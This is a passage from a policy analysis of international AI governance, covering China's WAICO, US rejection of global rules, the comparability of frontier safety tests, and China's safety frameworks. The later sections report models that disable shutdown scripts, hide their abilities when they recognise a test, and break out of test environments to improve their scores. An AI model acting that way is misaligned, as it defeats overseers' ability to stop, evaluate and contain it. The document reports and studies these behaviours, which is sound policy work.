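Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of a Chinese ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising a report by the Chinese business magazine Caixin, describes it as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. That is hard to reconcile with China's wish for the UN to lead. If capacity-building were the only aim, China could pay for training through existing UN agencies.

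Chinese officials reply that WAICO will support the UN and that members remain free to cooperate with anyone else. Kazakhstan, for example, joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. Governments like his can take both American chips and Chinese training, at least until the two groups adopt conflicting requirements.

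Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His support makes it harder to dismiss WAICO as an attack on the UN. But he was mainly defending wider participation rather than endorsing WAICO's plans for safety, and as Secretary-General he has good reason to welcome a project that China, one of the UN's most powerful members, has promised will support the UN.

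### Promises on training and safety

The criticism that WAICO has little safety content is stronger. Speakers at the Brookings dialogue described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. In November a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (developing countries). Cao and Sun's report of his remarks mentions no safety tests or duty to report incidents.

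China has made more specific promises on development. Xi pledged 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, new centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union, and the use of a Chinese weather-warning system in 30 countries. The training is modest in scale, since if about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get fewer than 40 over the five years. That could still help a small regulator, provided some of the trainees learned to test models.

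Some participants in the Brookings dialogue thought China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A university with little money can download a Chinese model and adapt it to a local language without asking anyone's permission. But WAICO is supposed to promote both safe AI and open-source AI, so its members will eventually have to decide whether some models are too dangerous to publish. They could agree to test only the most capable models before release, which would preserve most of the benefit for poorer countries.

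### The countries that stayed away

No G7 country was among the 29 original signatories or the eight that followed in July. Participants in the Brookings dialogue noted the absence of Western countries and said that few African countries had joined. The claim about African countries seems mistaken, since Stan counted ten among the first 29 and three more signed at the end of July.

Supporters see this membership as part of WAICO's purpose. The Economic Daily's *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that developing countries are severely under-represented and that governance is too fragmented. WAICO gives these countries a place from the beginning, while the G7 and the network of safety institutes choose their own members. Some countries do want such a place, but it is unclear how many. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026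 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the Shanghai conference. Many of the governments that sent officials therefore did not sign.

The United States' absence from WAICO matters most for frontier safety, because most of the largest training runs take place in the United States. WAICO lacks one of the two leading AI powers, just as an agreement among American allies would lack China. China says the organisation is open to everyone, but the United States has little reason to join a body in Shanghai whose host opposes American chip controls.

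## The case against common binding rules

Under President Trump, the United States objects to any global authority over AI, wherever it is based. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's science and technology office, told other governments in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). People who share this view often combine three arguments: that rules slow down the country that keeps them, that nobody yet knows which rules work, and that a world regulator would give too much power to large companies or to governments that censor. A person can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

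### The cost of restraint

US Vice President JD Vance made the competitive argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the declaration. He said in his *Remarks* (2025) that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and he credited America's lead in AI to an open regulatory environment that let companies experiment and invest. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised his argument as a defence of "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things without asking a regulator first.

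At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump called AI "almost completely good", accepted that it had "bad elements" that needed careful management, and said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He now uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. He did not name a rule or bill he wanted to stop.

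The competitive argument is strongest when two rivals sign the same rule and only one obeys it. An American company that broke the rule would risk lawsuits and leaks from its own staff. If a Chinese laboratory skipped the same tests with its government's approval, outsiders might never find out, and the treaty would slow only the United States. Delay also does harm when there is no rival, because a model that its developer holds back for three months cannot help anyone find a drug in that time. Kratsios compares AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks the world abandoned for decades. But opposition to nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so AI companies that want to avoid similar opposition have a reason to support rules that prevent a first disaster.

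The competitive case against a safety rule depends largely on whether the rule binds both sides. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of international standards for AI, describes a common fear that strict rules in one country will handicap its companies while other countries stay flexible. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and safety tests take one month. If only the Americans test, their lead shrinks to five months. If both countries test, Chinese models also come out a month later and the lead is still six months. A shared cap on ability would eliminate the lead, because American developers would stop at the cap and Chinese developers would reach it six months later. The leading country therefore has a much stronger competitive reason to oppose a cap than to oppose shared testing, provided it can check that its rival tests.

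The argument also relies on a judgement about how dangerous AI is. Kratsios has called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. At the UN in September 2026, Trump likened warnings about AI to climate change predictions that he believes have failed. The UN's scientists had just reported a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, according to Borenstein (2026) in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*.

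Even a slight risk can justify some delay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a month of testing costs the world $50 billion in lost benefits and that a disaster would cost $50 trillion. The tests are worth their cost if they cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points:

$50 billion ÷ $50 trillion = 0.001

Someone who thinks the total risk is smaller than that should oppose the tests, while someone who puts it at several per cent should probably support them, if they work.

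Trump's alternative is to enforce existing law. In September he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The threat of prosecution can deter American companies, but it does much less to deter foreign developers, and a conviction would come too late to prevent a harm such as an epidemic.

### Learning from different rules

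Even people who are not optimistic about AI can oppose common binding rules on the grounds that the science of AI risk is young. A global rule might require a test that later turns out to measure the wrong thing, and developers everywhere would then train their models to pass it.

Some scholars therefore favour "polycentric" governance, in which many authorities make rules. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) sets out the case that this lets governments experiment and learn from each other, but finds it unclear whether these authorities would organise themselves or come into conflict. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) adds that overlapping jurisdictions should find rules that suit local conditions more quickly, but leaves measuring these benefits to future research.

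A simple calculation shows what diversity gains and what it costs. Suppose four countries each choose a different way to test models, and each method independently has a 40% chance of catching the dangerous ones. The chance that at least one method works is:

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87

A single global method, chosen with the same lack of knowledge, has only a 40% chance. Diversity more than doubles the chance that somebody finds a good method. But if a dangerous model from any of the four countries can harm people in all of them, everyone is protected at the start only if all four methods work:

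0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026

That is less than 3%, compared with 40% under the single rule. So different rules are better for learning, but they protect people less in the meantime. They suit harms that are local, frequent and repairable, such as biased hiring software, because regulators can compare results within a few years. They are a poor fit for rare catastrophes, because a country with a useless test may get no sign of the problem until a disaster that also harms its neighbours.

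Countries can learn from each other only if they publish comparable results, so even a policy of diversity needs some shared reporting. Competition between regulators also doesn't always favour the best one. The EU's AI Act provides for national "sandboxes", in which companies try out AI systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that a sandbox may attract companies because it has a reputation for being easy.

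A common minimum could preserve some diversity in national rules. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that countries can coordinate on existential risks and basic rights without making all their rules uniform. For example, a treaty could require every country to test frontier models for help with biological weapons but let each choose its own method, so a bad method would not bind everyone. But a government could meet its duty with a very easy test, so negotiators would have to limit the choice of methods somewhat to secure a reliable level of protection.

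### Rules that expire or change

A poor rule does less damage if governments can get rid of it. They could write an agreement on AI in at least three ways.

| Design | If governments cannot agree on a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule lapses | A country that dislikes the rule only has to wait |
| Scheduled review | The old rule continues | A poor method can stay in force for years |
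| Technical annex that a majority can update | The majority decides | A country may have to follow changes it opposed |

Treaties in other fields offer precedents. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was first set to last 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995. Under the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a qualified majority can tighten existing limits for every member without a new treaty.

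The EU has gone some way towards revisable rules for AI. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a shift in the AI Act towards regulators who listen to practitioners, learn from experiments and adapt the rules. It argues that this requires some legal uncertainty, because companies and regulators have to work out together what abstract requirements mean in practice. But Kratsios names a lack of regulatory clarity as one of the two main obstacles to AI adoption in America, along with a lack of trust.

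The EU can also change its law through its own legislature, as it did with the Digital Omnibus, but rival countries have no shared legislature. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments with different priorities may face protracted negotiations. A technical annex therefore seems the most practical place for test methods and thresholds, which age quickly, while the duty to test could stay in the main text. The United States would probably want a veto over changes to the annex, which would slow updates. An expiry date limits how much a country can lose if its rival cheats, so two governments that distrust each other might accept a two-year trial even if they would reject a permanent treaty.

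### Who would benefit from a world regulator

In the Dailymotion recording of his Paris speech, Vance also tells the audience to be suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, saying that the people who most want strict rules are often those who already have an advantage in the market. Compliance has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. A testing team that costs $5 million a year would take 1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but half at one that earns $10 million.

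His suspicion gained some support in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing and verification requirements the two executives proposed. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that having a few companies and countries control AI was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. This concern is strongest for open-weight models. If an agreement banned publishing the most capable ones, customers would have to rent access from the companies that sell closed models.

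Other rules may have little effect on competition. Kratsios says the four largest American AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Compared with such spending, the cost of testing makes it only slightly harder to start developing frontier models, and a rule can exempt developers not working at the frontier.

Separate national rules can also be harder on small companies than common rules. Vance complained that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdens smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and that some block European users to avoid it. But the GDPR applies across the EU, and 27 unrelated national laws might have cost those firms more. Kratsios supports a single national framework for the United States, although internationally he wants AI governance to be "local". Interoperability between national rules, which Faveri and colleagues recommend,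 may be a cheaper remedy than a world regulator.

The objection that common rules could enable censorship is harder to answer. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Kratsios warns that centralised management in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". An agency with the power to approve every model could require models to refuse political questions. Rules that require monitoring users for signs of weapons research could also help a government find dissidents. Today a dissident may be able to use a model from a freer country, but a global rule could prevent this.

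Negotiators could reduce this danger by giving no international body authority over speech. They could also spread the power to block decisions among several governments, which *From Firms to Computation* predicts would make manipulation harder.

If the United States stayed away from international bodies while other countries kept writing standards, Chinese companies would gain more influence over the result. The Action Plan calls for countering Chinese influence in these bodies, but CSIS concludes from Kratsios's remarks at the UN that the administration would rather shrink their role than lead them.

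### Talking to China while rejecting global rules

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN that he would not stifle "something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Two days later, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held a dialogue on AI. Roytburg takes this as a sign that the Trump administration's public position does not fully match its private diplomacy.

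American officials reconcile the two by separating rules from diplomacy. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", according to Nextgov. But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Kratsios also hopes AI will lead to more bilateral diplomacy. The administration accepts some voluntary measures too. Its June order invites developers to share models early, and the administration endorsed the non-binding declaration at the New Delhi summit, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes.

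Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presents the talks with China as a way to manage risk between competitors. He said in November that the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On this view, the United States can receive a warning about a Chinese accident through the incident channel agreed in September without slowing its own developers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) offers some support for such modest steps. It describes binding global enforcement as unrealistic while rivals distrust each other, but finds that even partial coordination makes rivals' responses easier to predict.

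This position is coherent but may not be settled policy. Helberg said in June that the administration had not yet decided how far to go. Before his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. But hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. China's foreign ministry says Trump himself called for cooperation on superintelligence in Shenzhen, but its account describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

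Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. This exchange will be harder to keep separate from regulation than a warning about an accident would be. If American and Chinese testers adopted the same methods, those methods would be the start of a common standard, which either government could later make compulsory at home.

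## Can safety tests and risk thresholds be made comparable?

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would help a common rule only if the results meant the same thing in both countries. At present, two careful testers can check the same model for the same danger and disagree about whether it is safe to release. Testers have learned to remove some technical causes of disagreement, such as differences in software settings. Other causes are harder to remove because they come from choices about which attacker to worry about and how much risk to accept.

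### The steps of a test

If a regulator asks whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks, the tester first has to choose which threat to test for. A model that helps a beginner break into a badly protected website poses a different danger from one that helps an experienced team attack a power grid, and a test for one may be a poor measure of the other. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the shared guidance from the international network of government testers, advises evaluators to write down the purpose of a test and define the ability they want to measure before they begin, because these decisions limit what they can conclude from the score.

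The choice of tasks also affects whether results are comparable. Many cyber tests use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to find a hidden string of text, often by breaking into a practice computer. These puzzles vary widely in difficulty. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by nine members of the network in which one model succeeded on about 68% of its attempts at one set of puzzles and about 10% at another. A regulator that blocked every model scoring above 50% would block this model only if it tested with the first set.

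The tester then decides how much help to give the model, including which tools it gets (such as a command line for running programs), how much text it can produce, and how its instructions are worded. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's abilities "elicitation", and a tester who does it badly can make a dangerous model look safe. A tester can also overdo it by adjusting the instructions until they suit the particular questions in the test. NAAIMES therefore suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of the questions for these adjustments and keeping the rest unseen for the final score.

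Testers also have to decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on, to measure what an ordinary customer can get from it, or turn them off, to get closer to what a thief with the weights could get. Results can also depend on which company runs the model. NAAIMES warns that providers may offer the same model with materially different abilities, for example because some store the weights less precisely to save money.

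Finally, the tester chooses the number of attempts, scores the answers and compares the score with a limit. When the task is to find a hidden string of text, a computer can check the answer exactly. Grading a plan for a fraud takes judgment, so testers often use another AI model to do it and compare a sample of its grades with human ones.

Two regulators may be testing different kinds of things. The EU's rules for the most capable models apply to the model itself, while China's security assessment applies to a public service. A service can use a filter to block dangerous questions that the underlying model would answer. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on testing whole systems, because those are what people use. But the British institute, AISI, noted in February 2026 that evaluators had not settled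 on the best way to do this.

### Ten attempts instead of one

The number of attempts can change the verdict by itself. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Suppose every task in a test is like this one, and three regulators each block any model that scores above 50%. They all give a model the same tasks and ten attempts at each, but they count success differently.

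| What counts towards the score | Expected score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt, averaged | 20% | Cleared |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 89% | Blocked |
| Tasks solved on at least six of ten attempts | 0.6% | Cleared |

Independence is a strong assumption. A model that averages 20% might always solve the same fifth of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts would give the same score as one. Real models seem to fall between these two cases. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, two models attempted each of 79 puzzles ten times. One model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39.

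The right rule depends on the threat. A criminal who practises on a private copy of a program can fail nine times without consequence and will see at once when the tenth attempt works, so one success is enough. A novice who asks ten times for help with a biological weapon may get ten different answers and be unable to tell which is correct, so the average is probably a better guide to that danger.

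Luck can separate testers even if they follow identical rules. Suppose two countries both use the average, block any model that scores 25% or more, and give this model 100 independent attempts. Its true success rate is 20%, so they should clear it. But there is about a 13% chance that it will succeed 25 times or more, so the chance that the two countries reach opposite verdicts is:

2 × 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.23

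With 1,000 attempts each, opposite verdicts would be extremely rare. More attempts cost more money, however, and some tests need hours of expert grading.

The Canadian government recommends that nearly all results come with a confidence interval, which shows how much a score might change with a different set of similar questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. If a law set its limit at 80%, this test could not establish whether the model was above or below it.

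### What the joint exercises found

NAAIMES, under its earlier name, has published three joint testing exercises. China took part in none of them.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Several, unnamed |
| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Tasks | School maths, reading and general knowledge | More than 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, plus cyber tests | 156 agent tasks per language on fraud and data leaks, plus 119 cyber puzzles |
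| Main differences | Software settings and instructions | Human and automated grading | Grading, and the difficulty of the puzzles |

In the 2024 exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers gave one model the same school maths problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, more than five points below its score in the American test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how each team's software picked out the final answer. After the teams shared their code and fixed these problems, the model scored 96.2% in Singapore's test, 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British test.

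A reading test in the same exercise produced scores of 73.3 in Britain, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the United States. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had spent longer improving their instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. Such differences are a bigger problem for a treaty than mistakes, because a government that wants its developers to pass a test for dangerous abilities has a reason to write poor instructions.

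The 2025 exercise on languages tested whether safeguards worked outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the automated judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, the judge had accepted a harmful answer because it began with a warning. Differences in national law also caused problems. Some prompts asked for help infringing copyright, including that of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the Canadian graders had no violation to look for.

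For the cyber tests in that exercise, the institutes agreed on their instructions before they started, which sped up the review of the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The institutes also concluded they needed more detailed grading criteria, because even people working in the same language had interpreted the existing ones differently.

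Grading became harder when the institutes moved on to agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. Seah and colleagues found that AI judges disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter. Regulators who relied on such a judge could therefore unintentionally grade a Mandarin test more strictly than an English one.

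Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office ran the cyber puzzles (*AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They found that the choice of puzzles mattered far more than rewording the instructions or taking away one of the model's tools, neither of which made a significant difference. They also found faults in the tests. One puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail.

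The exercises are good evidence that testers can remove technical differences when they share code and records. They are weaker evidence about safety verdicts, because the institutes did not test whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons and did not decide whether any model was too dangerous to release. Even close allies have little practice at checking each other's verdicts. When the American and British institutes examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). Running different tests let them examine more than repeating the same ones would have, but it provided little evidence about whether the two institutes would have agreed on a verdict.

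A country can also take part in a test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute graded answers in one exercise and wrote new fraud tasks for the next, but there is no record of it running a model. A government in that position has to trust other countries' results. The United States did not join the agent exercise, although the testers used American software for some of the cyber puzzles.

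### Western and Chinese thresholds

A common rule also needs a limit, and many developers already set their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American research group METR, compares the policies of twelve companies, including South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42 but no Chinese developer. One element they share is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new protections.

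AI companies label their risk thresholds differently. Anthropic uses numbered AI Safety Levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical" levels of risk, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, as *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* explains. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a voluntary framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. Its "yellow lines" call for stronger protections and more oversight, and its "red lines" can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, which are also among the main risks in the EU's Code of Practice. Zhang and colleagues see countries increasingly converging on this approach.

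Frameworks with similar structures can set different limits. One of the Shanghai red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Even an ordinary search engine lowers those barriers a little, so two governments could both adopt this wording and still disagree about nearly every model, unless they also agreed on how much help is too much, who receives it, and what that person could have done without AI.

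The Shanghai framework names specific tests, including WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which both came from American research groups, so Chinese and American testers can already give their models the same questions. But these are multiple-choice tests, and a model might do well on them without being able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. An uplift study measures this ability more directly by comparing people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who have only internet search. NAAIMES left uplift studies out of its guidance, along with tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and the interpretation of results, so its members have so far agreed on the easier parts of testing.

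Vague limits may also make governments less willing to cooperate. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments in which players had to pool money to prevent a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it and understood the stakes. The same paper notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. Any developer with such a clause must be able to tell whether a competitor has passed the threshold, and there is no agreed test for that.

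### Who writes the methods

Several bodies write AI standards or guidance, for different purposes. ISO and the IEC write theirs through a joint committee that includes China and the United States. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Auditors can certify a company against it, but the certificate doesn't show what a particular model can do. The standards that CEN and CENELEC write for the AI Act mainly concern high-risk systems. Once the EU has published the reference of such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal duties that the standard covers. For the most capable models, the EU's Code of Practice already requires evaluations that other testers can reproduce.

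The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models and writes voluntary guidance. NAAIMES used CAISI's draft practices for automated tests as a basis for its own. In February 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, noted that the network's early consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. American methods are spreading even though the White House rejects global governance of AI.

China's main body for AI security standards is a national committee called TC260. Its 2025 standard for assessing the security of public AI services contains numerical thresholds, according to Zhang and colleagues, so Chinese regulators are used to judging models by a score, although mostly for harmful content. TC260 has also written guidelines on AI emergencies and drafted a plan for further standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how widely they use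 it and how intelligent it is.

China has also invited other countries to develop tests with it. In July 2026, at a UN summit on AI in Geneva, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, launched an initiative on "co-building" ways to evaluate large AI models. It asked organisations around the world to pool their testing skills and benchmarks. Tanner and colleagues mention no foreign partners, agreed tests or thresholds, so the initiative is probably an opening offer. The ITU, which organised the summit and has both the United States and China as members, could host the work.

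There is some demand for such work on both sides. CAICT staff contributed to the World Internet Conference's 2026 report, which calls for "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence" from safety tests and for thresholds set in advance. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes a growing consensus across jurisdictions that regulate AI differently, including the EU, China and the United States, that today's evaluations fall short.

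A shared method could lead to mutual recognition in stages. Testers would first agree on a written protocol, including the number of attempts and the scoring rule. Laboratories in each country would then run it on the same models and show that their scores agreed within a stated margin. Each regulator could then accept the other's results but apply its own limit, as authorities already do with chemical safety data. Regulators would accept each other's model approvals last, because that requires similar limits as well as similar scores. Independent evaluators could do some of the testing. Participants in the Brookings dialogue in July generally agreed that the world needs such evaluators in addition to the government institutes.

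### Tests that are too sensitive to share

Besides the answers to weapons tests, testers have to protect records of successful jailbreaks, which criminals could use as a manual. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada would therefore share these records only with the developer and with trustworthy bodies such as the members of NAAIMES, a group that does not include China. The department also recommends withholding a large proportion of ordinary test questions.

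A rival government would probably get only the public account of how the evaluators built and checked the test, perhaps with a few invented examples. It could use this to judge whether the test was sensible, but not to rerun it. The United States and China would therefore find it hardest to compare results for the dangers that most need a common limit.

To get around this, two countries could each write secret questions to a shared specification, run their tests on the same open-weight models, and exchange only the scores, in confidence. If the two tests ranked the models in nearly the same order, each government would have some reason to trust the other's test without having seen the questions. They could also use the scores to work out how results on one test correspond to results on the other. A government might still lie about its scores, but that is a problem of verification rather than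 measurement.

Many testing methods are much less sensitive. Rules for counting attempts, reporting uncertainty, checking automated judges and keeping records contain no information about weapons. American and Chinese testers could agree on these before deciding whether to share anything more sensitive.

### A trial that could settle the question

The best evidence would come from a blind trial. Laboratories in the United States, China and at least one other country would test the same 20 open-weight models for one kind of cyber ability, using a protocol and limit agreed in advance. The organisers would secretly strengthen or weaken some models and include many close to the limit, since agreement about an obviously harmless model proves little. Each laboratory would submit its scores and verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

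If two laboratories judged the 20 models by tossing coins, they would agree on at least 18 only about once in 5,000 trials. If the American and Chinese laboratories agreed on at least 18, including most of the borderline models, their measurements could support a common rule on cyber ability. If they still disagreed after sharing their code and records, governments would do better to start with rules that need no common score, such as reporting accidents and protecting model weights.

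The laboratories could also all get the same wrong result. Some agents in the 2025 exercise wrote that they were in a simulation, and NAAIMES warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if its output doesn't show that it has. The trial should therefore include an uplift study with human volunteers and safe practice targets. If the volunteers achieved much more with models that scored above the limit than with models that scored below it, regulators would have good reason to think that the limit separated dangerous models from safer ones.

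## Do China's domestic safeguards match its diplomacy?

Chinese officials call abroad for AI to stay under human control, but the country's binding rules for generative AI mostly concern content. Shared tests would do little good if China did not make its own developers act on the results. Official statements are weak evidence of what a government will do because they are easy to publish. New institutions and delayed products are stronger evidence, since institutions cost money and delays mean giving up revenue. Foreign testers can also measure how a model behaves, whatever its developer has promised.

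### Three versions of an advisory framework

China's fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has published each September since 2024. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warned that AI could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that a future system might gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* describes it as China's first such framework with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

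| Version | On loss of control | On misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | A possible future risk | Help with weapons and cyberattacks |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | Prevention becomes a governing principle | More on the abuse of open models, and a way to grade risks |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Reported cases of models that resist shutdown, deceive testers or break out of tests | A separate section on AI and cyberattacks, including attacks that agents start by themselves |

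Version 2.0 kept the first version's structure and added detail, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the change a "major leap" because the aim had moved from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control.

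TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete about how control might fail. It describes models that disabled the shutdown script when ordered to shut down, and models that noticed a test and hid what they could do. Other models broke out of a test environment into real external systems to improve their scores, behavior that closely resembles the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face. TC260 adds that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people may not be able to predict or control where this leads.

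The same document makes promoting AI innovation its first priority, and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. An American reader could fairly conclude that "safety" in this text also covers China's economic interests. TC260 releases each version during the yearly national cybersecurity week, so the timing of this release, shortly before Xi met Trump in Washington, is little evidence of motive.

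None of the three versions is law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told CCTV News' *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again!* (2026) that regulators can still use the framework to assess the companies they supervise, and that companies that follow it gain credibility with customers. His point is plausible because TC260 wrote version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Xinhua's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released* (2026). A company that needs the regulator's approval to launch a chatbot has a reason to read the regulator's preferred guidance. But the framework imposes no fine for ignoring its passages on loss of control.

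State planning documents offer somewhat better evidence. Zhang and colleagues note that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The plan directs officials rather than developers, but it suggests that the leadership has at least considered an AI accident on the scale of a natural disaster. But official opinion isn't uniform. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely in the near term.

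### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China's nearest equivalent to the British and American institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), founded in February 2025. Its leaders include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). All three have warned publicly about the dangers of superhuman AI. The title of a Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), suggests that the initiative came largely from scientists like them. The study calls CnAISDA's creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of frontier AI.

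CnAISDA has little of the authority that the word "institute" implies. In Chinese it calls itself a research network, and as a network it relies on its members' staff and laboratories. One member is CAICT, the government-affiliated institute that tests coding models. The Cyberspace Administration, not CnAISDA, has the power to keep a public AI service off the market.

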